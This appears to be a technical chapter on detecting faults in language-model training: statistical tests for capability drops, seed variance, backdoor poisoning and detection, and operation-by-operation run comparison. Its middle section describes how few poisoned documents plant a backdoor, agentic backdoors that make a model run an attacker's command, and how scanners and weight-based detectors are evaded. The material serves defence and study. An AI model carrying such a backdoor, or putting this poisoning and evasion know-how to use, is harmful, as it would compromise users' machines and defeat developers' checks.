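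In simulations by Kübler and colleagues, the pooled test worked best when every task had declined a little, while the max-drop test worked best when only one task had declined. Their results for real models include a possible example of a decline in one task. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit weights lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it had 17 losses and only 4 gains, and the max-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014. This could still be chance, since they examined 17 model variants. A checker who saw such a result should repeat the test with new science questions.

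The same method can also detect faults in serving software. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7 percent, compared with 57.2 percent for the original model. Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the 4-bit version with different serving software and found a much smaller drop, so they suspect a bug in the software used first.

### How many questions a test needs

Kübler and colleagues also give a formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a real drop. Let *N* be the number of questions, *p* the flip rate and *d* the true drop in accuracy, with both *p* and *d* written as fractions. If there is no decline, the measured drop varies around zero with a standard error of about √(*p*/*N*). A 5 percent one-sided test sounds the alarm when the measured drop exceeds 1.645 standard errors, so

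power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − *d* × √(*N*/*p*))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For 80 percent power, the expression in brackets has to equal −0.842. The true drop must then be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, which gives

*N* = 2.487² × *p* / *d*² ≈ 6.2 × *p* / *d*²

The table shows the number of questions this requires.

| True drop | Flip rate 5% | Flip rate 10% | Flip rate 20% |
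|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 34,300 | 68,700 | 137,400 |
| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,200 | 12,400 |
| 3 points | 340 | 690 | 1,370 |
| 10 points | impossible | 62 | 124 |

(A 10-point drop requires at least 10 percent of the answers to flip.)

For a given drop in accuracy, the test is weaker when more answers flip between right and wrong, because flips unrelated to the damage add noise. It therefore helps to remove avoidable randomness, for example by having both models always choose their most probable next token.

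By the same formula, pooling a damaged slice with unaffected questions greatly increases the number of questions needed to detect the damage. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 10 points on a slice that makes up 1 percent of a test suite and leaves everything else alone. The suite's overall score falls by 0.1 points. At a flip rate of 10 percent, detecting that drop takes 6.18 × 0.1 / 0.001², or about 618,000 questions. Detecting the 10-point drop by testing the slice alone takes 6.18 × 0.2 / 0.1², or about 124 questions, even at a flip rate of 20 percent, which is plausible for a damaged slice.

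The exact test is a little stricter than the formula when there are few flips, so 150 questions would be safer. Testing many slices at once also requires a stricter threshold and more questions per slice. But the pooled suite would still need thousands of times as many questions, including about 6,000 from the damaged slice.

Kübler and colleagues suggest reducing the work further by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions. The outcome was the same every time on 5,604 of them. Removing these nearly halved the test and kept 86 to 89 percent of the flips that two kinds of compression caused.

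Removing questions that the old model always gets right works well for detecting a slight general decline, but it is risky for detecting narrow damage. If a fault destroys an ability that used to be solid, those questions will show it most clearly. It is safer to remove only the questions that the old model always gets wrong.

### Variation between training runs

The McNemar test compares two particular sets of weights, treating the questions as a random sample and the models as fixed. This suits quantization, pruning of a finished model or a change to the serving software, because the new model comes directly from the old one. It also suits a team that only wants to know whether its next release is worse than the last one.

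The test can't show whether a change to the training code caused the harm. Two runs of the same code with different seeds also produce models with different abilities, and the test will detect that difference if it is large enough. Adding questions makes this worse, since a larger test can detect smaller differences between healthy runs.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, comparing several training sets and schedules with single runs. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had been studying, so they withdrew five conclusions.

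The usual margin of error for a test of that size was ±3.4 points, which reflects how much the score depends on the questions chosen for the test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found the variation between runs to be roughly twice as large. A paired statistical test between the first two runs would almost certainly have shown that the second model was worse. That result would have been correct, even though both runs used the same code and data.

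Most of the fall in the second run came from logic questions, where the score dropped from 56.2 to 35.6. In that run the model also failed to put its answer on the requested line 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the other runs. Someone who saw only this run could easily have blamed the last code change for damaging the model's logic skills.

Three runs are too few to measure the variation well. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos work for a company that releases Greek models. They also trained only small added sets of weights, a method called LoRA, so the figure may not apply to pretraining.

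The evidence for pretraining is better. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the random starting weights. They report that the variation in scores between seeds was generally well below the 95 percent margin of error from sampling the questions. But that margin is about twice the standard error, so it is fairer to compare the standard deviation between seeds with the standard error itself.

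| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from sampling questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

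On this basis, variation between seeds was the larger of the two sources of noise in 5 of the 14 benchmark versions that Madaan and colleagues tested. Neither source is small enough to ignore, and their relative size depends on the test. The Greek result isn't a complete exception, though it looks extreme.

### When to repeat the training

A checker needs repeated runs when the question is about the training code or data, the two versions come from separate runs, and the suspected drop is not much larger than the variation between seeds. For a difference of Δ points and a standard deviation of σ, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate the number of runs of each version as

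*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

The constants correspond to 90 percent power in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. With σ at 4.4 points, confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take 11 runs of each version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take 40. Neither was feasible for them. Because σ is uncertain, the number of runs of each version needed to confirm the 6.3-point effect ranges from 3 to about 400 across σ's confidence interval.

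Steadier tests need far fewer runs. Under the looser standard used for the McNemar test above, 80 percent power and a one-sided test, the constants fall to 1.645 and 0.842. Detecting a 1-point drop on HellaSwag would then take only one run of each version, provided the checker already knows that σ is about 0.21. On HumanEval, where σ is 1.11, it would take 16 runs of each. Large effects, such as the long-context gap between the OlmPool designs, don't require repeated runs.

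When a second training run costs too much, the most practical substitute is to measure how much scores fluctuate across the last checkpoints of a single run, which Heineman and colleagues used to estimate the variation between seeds. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores for 1-billion-parameter models varied over a range of 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints. Someone who compares only one checkpoint from each run could mistake some of this fluctuation for damage. Averaging the scores of several checkpoints makes the comparison less noisy.

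This substitute could miss occasional failures. If one run in three goes wrong early and settles at a lower score, as may have happened with the Greek model, that run's last checkpoints could still agree closely with each other. Only another run would show that the low score was due to chance.

Repeating a biased test also doesn't correct its bias. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 fine-tuned models scored about 3 points lower on common-sense questions than the original. When they asked the same questions in a form that restricted how the model could answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original. The repeatable drop in the first test came from the way the models presented their answers, although it had looked like forgetting.

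Some behaviours are much steadier than accuracy. In the three runs with different seeds, the model reasoned in Greek every time, and the typical length of its reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. The language of a model's output is easy to check automatically, and checking for sudden changes in it would have caught many of M2M-100's worst translations.

### Testing early checkpoints

Right-or-wrong scores are least useful early in training, when a fault would be easiest to fix. After 210 billion tokens, the models that Madaan and colleagues trained scored 4.1 percent on GSM8K, so a bug that ruined their arithmetic could have lowered that score by at most 4.1 points. They scored 25.9 percent on MMLU, a broad four-choice exam on which guessing gets 25 percent, so a bug that erased their knowledge of history might not have changed that score at all.

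Changing the form of the question can reduce the variation in scores between seeds. In standard MMLU, the model is given four answers and must reply with a letter. When Madaan and colleagues instead checked which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the score rose to 37.5 percent and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.57 to 0.22. The models had evidently learned some of the material before they learned to answer with a letter.

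A more general solution is to measure bits per byte on the correct answers. The checker gives the model the question followed by the correct answer and measures the loss on the answer alone. The model doesn't have to produce the answer, so the measure can show a change in ability long before the model answers any question correctly.

Heineman and colleagues used a signal-to-noise ratio to compare this measure with ordinary scores. The signal is the spread of scores among models trained on different data with similar computing power, and the noise is the fluctuation in scores among a model's last few checkpoints. For models with a billion parameters, the ratio improved most in mathematics and programming.

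| Benchmark | Ratio with ordinary scores | Ratio with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 |

HellaSwag improved little because its ordinary scores were already fairly steady. The signal here comes from healthy models trained on different data, so the ratios don't directly measure how well bits per byte detects faults. Still, the same noise can hide a fault that harms mathematics, and bits per byte is much less noisy on most of these tests.

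Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for scores such as bits per byte, where the McNemar test doesn't apply because there are no right or wrong answers to count. For each question, the checker randomly decides whether to swap the two models' scores, then recalculates the average difference. After repeating this thousands of times, the checker counts how often the random swaps produce a decline at least as large as the real one. Like the McNemar test, this compares two fixed models and doesn't account for variation between seeds.

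Like any loss, bits per byte also favors a model that predicts the exact wording and format of the reference answer, and it can't show whether the model would produce that answer on its own. Once a model performs a task well above chance, the checker should test it by having it do the task, and keep bits per byte as a second, less noisy measurement.

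## Looking for behaviour that appears only with a trigger

For example, a model might write unsafe login code only when the prompt names a particular software library. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor. If neither the held-out text nor the test questions name the library, loss and task scores can both be perfect even though the model has the backdoor. Adding more questions of the same kind or repeating the training runs won't reveal it.

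### How little poisoned text it takes

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter for every size, and also trained versions of the two smallest on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, and 250 was far too few to show in the average loss. With three seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models.

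The test for the backdoor compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 passages, with and without the trigger phrase at the end of the passage. A rise of more than 50 means noticeably garbled text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest one. An attacker therefore needs about the same number of documents to plant a backdoor in a larger training set, where they are harder to find.

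In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, so these did not reveal the poisoning either. Both experiments used simple behaviours, and more complex ones might take more poisoned documents to teach.

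### Whether later training removes a backdoor

When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text, the trigger's success rate fell slowly. The speed of the decline varied with how the poisoned text had been mixed in, and they could not determine why. They report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, although they did not test a realistic version of that stage.

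A later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found backdoors that did survive. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks on a computer, using only clean data for instruction training, preference training and reinforcement learning. The hidden behaviour was to run an attacker's command on the user's machine.

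After all three stages, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts with one kind of trigger, and on 10.5 percent of those with another. Smaller models did so less often. On standard clean prompts, the rate was 0.0 percent. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3 percent.

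The two studies differ in too many ways to explain the disagreement with confidence. Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens in their main runs, about 240 times as many as 250 of the earlier study's documents contain. But when they cut the poisoned share to 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the earlier amount, the largest model still ran the command on some prompts, though this result comes from single runs. A checker shouldn't rely on later training to remove a backdoor.

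Later training can also bring out behaviour that depends on a trigger. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation, but it began to work after instruction training. Testing the pretrained model could have shown almost nothing, even with the right trigger, so the tests need repeating after each stage of training.

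### The odds of finding a trigger by chance

Suppose the trigger is a sequence of *k* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*, and a tester gives the model prompts made of tokens drawn uniformly at random. The trigger starts at any given position with probability 1/*V*ᵏ. A prompt of *L* tokens has *L* − *k* + 1 possible starting positions, so in *N* prompts the expected number of occurrences is

*N* × (*L* − *k* + 1) / *V*ᵏ

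When this number is well below 1, it is roughly the chance of hitting the trigger at least once. Counting every position is reasonable because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a trigger's position in the prompt has a negligible effect. The table gives the chance for a million prompts of 1,000 tokens each, or about a billion positions.

| Trigger length | Vocabulary of 32,000 | Vocabulary of 200,000 |
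|---|---|---|
| 1 token | Near certain (about 31,000 occurrences) | Near certain (about 5,000 occurrences) |
| 2 tokens | 62% | 2.5% |
| 3 tokens | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 5 tokens | 1 in 34 trillion | 1 in 320 quadrillion |
| 8 tokens | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 10³³ |

The last two rows show realistic trigger lengths. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) experimented with triggers of five and eight tokens.

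They also found that part of a trigger is often enough, which improves the odds of setting off the behaviour with random prompts. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time, so random prompts would easily reveal that backdoor. Models with 8 billion parameters responded more reliably to three or more of the five tokens. If any three of the tokens in a row, in any order, are enough, 60 sequences work. With the larger vocabulary, the chance that random prompts include one of them is still only about 1 in 130,000.

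A trigger made of ordinary words will turn up in real requests more often than the table suggests, because real requests are not random tokens. If one request in a million contains the trigger, a sample of 10,000 requests has a 1 percent chance of including it, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day would receive it about 100 times daily.

### Testing a list of suspected triggers

A checker who has some idea of the trigger can do much better. In the library example, the checker could take the 10,000 most used libraries, ask the suspect model and a reference model to write login code with each one, and run an automatic security scanner on the answers. If the trigger library is on the list, the test will include its name.

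If the trigger isn't on the list, a similar name may or may not set off the behaviour. Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled their trigger, and after some further clean training these almost never worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues found partial triggers that did work. Together, these results suggest that how closely a phrase must match the trigger varies from model to model.

Even with the right trigger, revealing the behaviour may take many attempts. In the weaker case from Hu and colleagues, 32 attempts per prompt revealed the behaviour on 10.5 percent of prompts. At that rate, trying 20 different prompts 32 times each would reveal it about 89 percent of the time, if the prompts are independent. That takes 640 answers for each suspected trigger, or 6.4 million for a list of 10,000 triggers.

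Many harmless phrases also switch on a behaviour. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on LessWrong, uses this example to argue that a search for arbitrary triggers will raise many false alarms, and that a defender has to know what the attacker wants. Comparing the model with a healthy reference model avoids many of these false alarms, since the reference also answers in Spanish. The post's argument is stronger when the checker has no reference, or when healthy models differ widely in the behaviour being tested.

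### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs no list. It exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce poisoned examples, trigger included.
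2. Pick out strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary questions and rank the strings by three signs: the model pays little attention to the string while processing the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answers differ from its usual ones.
4. Try the ten best candidates on more questions, and raise an alarm if any of them changes the answers enough.

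The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models (88 percent) that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13. Most misses occurred because the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not reach the top ten.

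Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the models with fixed outputs.

| Poisoned model | BAIT | ICLScan | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT works only for fixed outputs, and ICLScan can be used only if the target behaviour is already known. The winning method's developers ran the comparison, and both rival methods did worse in it than their own developers had claimed.

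Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the team planted all its backdoors by fine-tuning. The scanner's first step relies on a chat marker that a base model fresh from pretraining may not have learned.

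The scanner isn't given the target behaviour in advance, but its final step still needs a way to identify a harmful change. For insecure code, the team used a program that counts known types of vulnerability. A backdoor that gave slightly worse medical advice would need a different measure, so the LessWrong post's point about knowing the attacker's aim still partly applies.

Memorisation may not be universal either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of it in their own backdoored model.

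*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger without running the model. It applies a fixed statistical rule to the weights of a fine-tuned model and ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. In two small models, GPT-2 Medium and SmolLM2-360M, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The rule succeeded in none of 16 cases where the attacker had designed the backdoor to evade it, and the evasion did not weaken the backdoor. A high hit rate against attackers who don't know about a detector is therefore weak evidence that it will catch attackers who do.

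### Classifiers on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. It can learn to recognise when the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which probes did this on deliberately backdoored models with an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that a random triggered case would score higher than a random normal one more than 99 percent of the time. Some of the probes were trained on generic pairs of examples that did not contain the trigger.

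*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched languages after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the trigger and used it to find those features.

A probe also can't reveal the damage until it is run on a prompt that contains the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a defender to have such prompts. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it before release. Even in monitoring, false alarms are a serious problem when triggers are rare. If one request in a million contains the trigger, a probe that catches 99 percent of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will produce about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

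Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that does not need the exact trigger. They fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour, because these prompts do not trigger it. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for those on which the activations still differ.

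One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of ten prompts, the group about Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above the mean difference, and a group about obsession with fictional franchises was 2.7 above it. Neither group contained the trigger, but their topics together nearly describe it.

Across eight backdoored models, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. Random rankings scored between 0.16 and 0.31. The method produces a ranking for a person to examine, so it has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense. Someone who checks the top 5 percent reads 26 groups even when the model is healthy.

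Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which probably inflated the results. The method also helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, since no ordinary prompt resembles it in meaning.

There is little evidence for their claim that an attacker cannot evade the method without weakening the backdoor. In one simulated evasion, the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place while the trigger still worked 48 percent of the time, often enough that the backdoor could do a great deal of harm.

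### Searching the training data

Someone with access to the training data can search it for poisoned documents. This avoids having to guess the trigger but works only if the documents look unusual. A filter could flag gibberish by its high loss, but it would miss poisoned text that reads normally. Souly and colleagues warn that such filters may also raise false alarms, because real text is full of oddities.

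Because the training data is so large, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate would flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in that study contain about 260 million documents. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would then produce about 260,000 false alarms and find at most 250 poisoned documents.

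But the search doesn't have to find every poisoned document. Removing 150 of the 250 would leave 100, and the attack failed with 100. Souly and colleagues also note that the defender can examine both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to the poisoned documents.

Checking the data in separate parts can miss this kind of behaviour, though. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. A model fine-tuned on the same lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt contained a trigger name, and never otherwise.

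A checker who trains a test model on a suspicious batch by itself could therefore approve data that plants a backdoor in the full mixture, so the test has to use the mixture that the real model will be trained on. Clarke and colleagues used small models and fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much this effect matters in pretraining. They also found that a minimum number of poisoned examples was necessary however much clean data they added, so again, removing only some of the poisoned examples can help.

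### What cryptography proves about undetectable backdoors

All these detectors fail on some backdoors, and for certain backdoors no practical detector can exist. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that such backdoors exist for classifiers that give each input one of two labels, such as approving or refusing a loan. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays a dishonest company to train the classifier, and the company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the answer for any input by changing that input slightly. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

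One of their theorems concerns a checker who can only submit inputs and read the answers. It applies to any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. In the proof, the backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the key. To find an input on which the honest and backdoored versions differ, the checker would have to forge a signature, so a larger test suite does not help.

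In the other main result, the checker can read every weight and all the training data. The result covers two simple types of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The proofs assume that some mathematical problems, including some about high-dimensional grids called lattices, are too hard to solve in practice. The dishonest company uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

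Neither result shows that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a language model. Training a language model adjusts all its weights over many steps, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the random starting weights would survive this training. The signature method works on networks in general, but it adds components that someone inspecting the weights might notice. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest that poisoned training data would probably leave detectable traces, which is consistent with the partial success of current scanners.

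Extra training isn't guaranteed to remove such behaviour in theory either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that it still computes the same function but can't be changed by gradient descent, the standard training method. In practice, a network that didn't respond to training at all would look suspicious.

A defender who controls the training is in a much stronger position. The second result depends on the attacker choosing the random numbers, so a defender who supplies them blocks that particular attack. An outside customer would also need proof that the company had run the agreed program correctly, and producing that proof takes much more work than the training itself. The proof would show only that the program ran as agreed. If the company also designed the training method, the method itself could be dishonest, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that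 harder case to future work.

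## Comparing two training runs operation by operation

A defender who controls the training can also check the computation directly, without relying on the model's behaviour. The defender runs the same training steps twice, once with the suspect code and once with a trusted version, and finds the first point where the numbers differ. Any difference counts, however small, so the comparison can reveal faults that would never show in a loss or a test score.

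### A fault that took five days to not find

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault at ByteDance during the training of a model for text and images on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, an alarm went off because the adjustments to the weights were unusual in size. Engineers spent five days repeating the run with different settings and swapping pieces of code, but made no progress.

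The fault was in a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. The kernel helps update the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. It had a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on the timing of parallel operations, and this corrupted a few rows when certain rare patterns of tokens came up. The bug had been in PyTorch, a widely used software library, for seven years.

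The faulty run and a healthy one had exactly the same loss at step 3,080 and differed by about 0.00001 nats at step 3,081. In the K2 Team's largest run, the loss usually fluctuated by 1,200 times that much from one step to the next. The engineers were also looking in the wrong place, because the incorrect rows had no effect until the following step read them, and visible symptoms appeared at different steps in different reruns. By the time the loss curves had clearly separated, most of the GPUs held wrong numbers.

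### Behaviour, closeness and identity

Zhou and colleagues distinguish three levels of agreement between runs. At the weakest level, the runs behave alike, with similar loss curves and test scores. Sliced loss and paired skill tests check for this level of agreement, and two runs can pass them while their internal numbers differ.

A stricter check compares the two runs' internal numbers, which the software stores in arrays called tensors, and accepts any difference below a tolerance. The tolerance is hard to choose because a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in the scores the model gives to possible next tokens but serious in a constant that rescales a whole layer.

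The strictest level is bitwise identity, where every bit of every compared tensor is the same. This needs no tolerance, but it seems unrealistic at first because GPUs often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and the order affects rounding. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. These same rounding differences can flip an unchanged model's answers.

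OpGuard, built by Zhou and colleagues, removes this variation by fixing the random seeds, the order of the data, the choice of library routines and the order in which GPUs combine their results. It does not control the timing of custom code, since correct code should give the same answer whatever the timing. Fixing the order of operations does not have to slow training. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured step times at ByteDance within 0.01 percent of normal.

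If training is deterministic, two healthy runs agree to the last bit, so the noise floor is zero. Altenbernd and Wiesner relied on this when they injected hardware errors. Repeated runs without an error ended with exactly the same weights, so they could attribute any drift to the error. They found drift regardless of which matrix-multiplication kernel the error was in.

Allowing small differences between the runs works much less well. When Zhou and colleagues switched off these controls and accepted differences of up to 0.001, OpGuard found the exact location of only 7 of 20 known faults. With a tolerance of 0.00001, it found 10.

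### Finding the first mismatch

Saving every tensor in full would make training about 3,000 times slower, so OpGuard saves a 32-bit fingerprint of each one instead. It cuts the tensor into 32-bit pieces and records whether each bit position has an odd or even number of ones across the pieces, writing 1 for odd and 0 for even. With four-bit pieces, for example, the fingerprint of 0101, 0011 and 1000 is 1110. If an error changes the first piece to 0100, the fingerprint becomes 1111.

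The comparison has four steps:

1. Run both versions briefly to find operations that they share, such as an attention block or a normalisation step.
2. Run both from the same checkpoint on the same data, and record fingerprints before and after each shared operation.
3. Match the two records. One version may merge operations or run them in a slightly different order, so OpGuard first pairs operations that are easy to identify and then fills in those between them.
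4. Go through the matched pairs in order and stop at the first whose fingerprints differ.

Everything before that point is identical as far as the fingerprints can show. Later differences may simply be consequences of the first.

A random error has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of leaving the fingerprint unchanged. But swapping two rows of a tensor never changes it, and two identical errors cancel out. Zhou and colleagues accept this because accidental faults rarely cancel. A saboteur who has read the fingerprint code could choose errors that do, so a check against sabotage needs a cryptographic fingerprint, which takes longer to compute.

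### Twenty faults at ByteDance

ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard on 20 faults that simpler methods had not resolved. In every case, it led them to the faulty operation or to the first operation that used its output. The table shows five of these faults.

| Symptom | Cause | Step of first mismatch | Search by hand | With OpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss drifts | Race condition in the embedding kernel | 3,080 | 5 days | 15 minutes |
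| Rare crash | Faulty chip changed one bit | 4,232 | 14 days | 30 minutes |
| Attention gradients drift | Kernel used shared memory too early | 95 | 4 days | 10 minutes |
| Run goes wrong after a restart | Name clash set a step counter to zero | 1 | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| Tokens go to different experts | Two programs counted tokens in different bins | 1 | 4 hours | 5 minutes |

The times are not quite comparable. The manual times run from the first report of a problem to a proposed fix, while the OpGuard times are engineers' estimates of how long they spent examining its results, excluding the reruns. All 20 cases also began with a visible symptom, so they can't be used to estimate how many faults go unnoticed.

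A mismatch doesn't prove harm either. One of the 20 arose because two versions of the optimizer, the code that adjusts the weights, added up numbers differently. Each new model also produced 2 to 10 harmless mismatches at first, for example in padding that no later operation reads. Engineers took two or three minutes to dismiss each one.

The mismatch appeared in the first or second step in 14 of the 20 cases, so comparing only the first two steps would have exposed most of these faults. In the other six, it took between 35 and 4,955 steps to appear.

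Fingerprinting every operation makes training take up to 1.95 times as long. The usual setting skips some basic operations that engineers trust, which lowers this to between 1.25 and 1.45 times. Two fully fingerprinted runs of 100 steps therefore take no longer than about 390 ordinary steps. By contrast, detecting a 0.0005-nat rise in average loss between separately seeded runs took more than 500 complete runs of each version in the earlier example.

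Zhou and colleagues also tried OpGuard on ten reported bugs in public training software, and it found the first faulty operation in eight.

### Silent hardware errors

A software bug is present in every copy of the code, but a hardware fault usually affects one chip. A checker can therefore look for hardware faults by comparing a chip's results with another chip's, or with its own from another moment. OpGuard has a lighter mode for this that checks only the data passing between processors and adds at most about 1 percent to the running time. It has found 21 faulty machines, all of which had passed the manufacturers' tests.

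Most of these faults are easy to miss. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million monitored GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. Only three caused a visible failure, which is consistent with the simulations by Tyagi and colleagues, where many runs ended with normal perplexity.

Their system works within a single run. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later, so the system can compare fingerprints of the original and recomputed results. It also tests some of the large multiplications by adding up their outputs in two ways. Together these checks slowed training by 0.86 percent. Other checks later revealed one more faulty GPU, whose errors were in an operation the system did not cover.

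*TrainSDC* directly compares exact checks with thresholds on two small models with injected errors. Its defence computes attention's queries and keys twice. Attention compares these numbers to pick out relevant earlier tokens. Errors in them barely changed the loss at first but led to the largest change in it by the end of training. For errors elsewhere in the forward pass (the part of a step that makes predictions), the defence checks for unusual jumps in the size of the signals.

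The repeated calculation caught every error in the queries and keys. But over the whole forward pass, the defence caught only 43 percent of errors in one model and 41 percent in the other when each error corrupted ten numbers. When each error corrupted 100,000 numbers, it caught 86 and 78 percent. Many of the missed errors were in the attention scores and weights, which the software calculated from the queries and keys only once.

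Checking every operation by repeating it takes more compute but may be practical. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, does this partly by using time when the GPUs would otherwise be idle. On up to 32 GPUs, this added 3 to 14 percent overhead compared with unprotected training.

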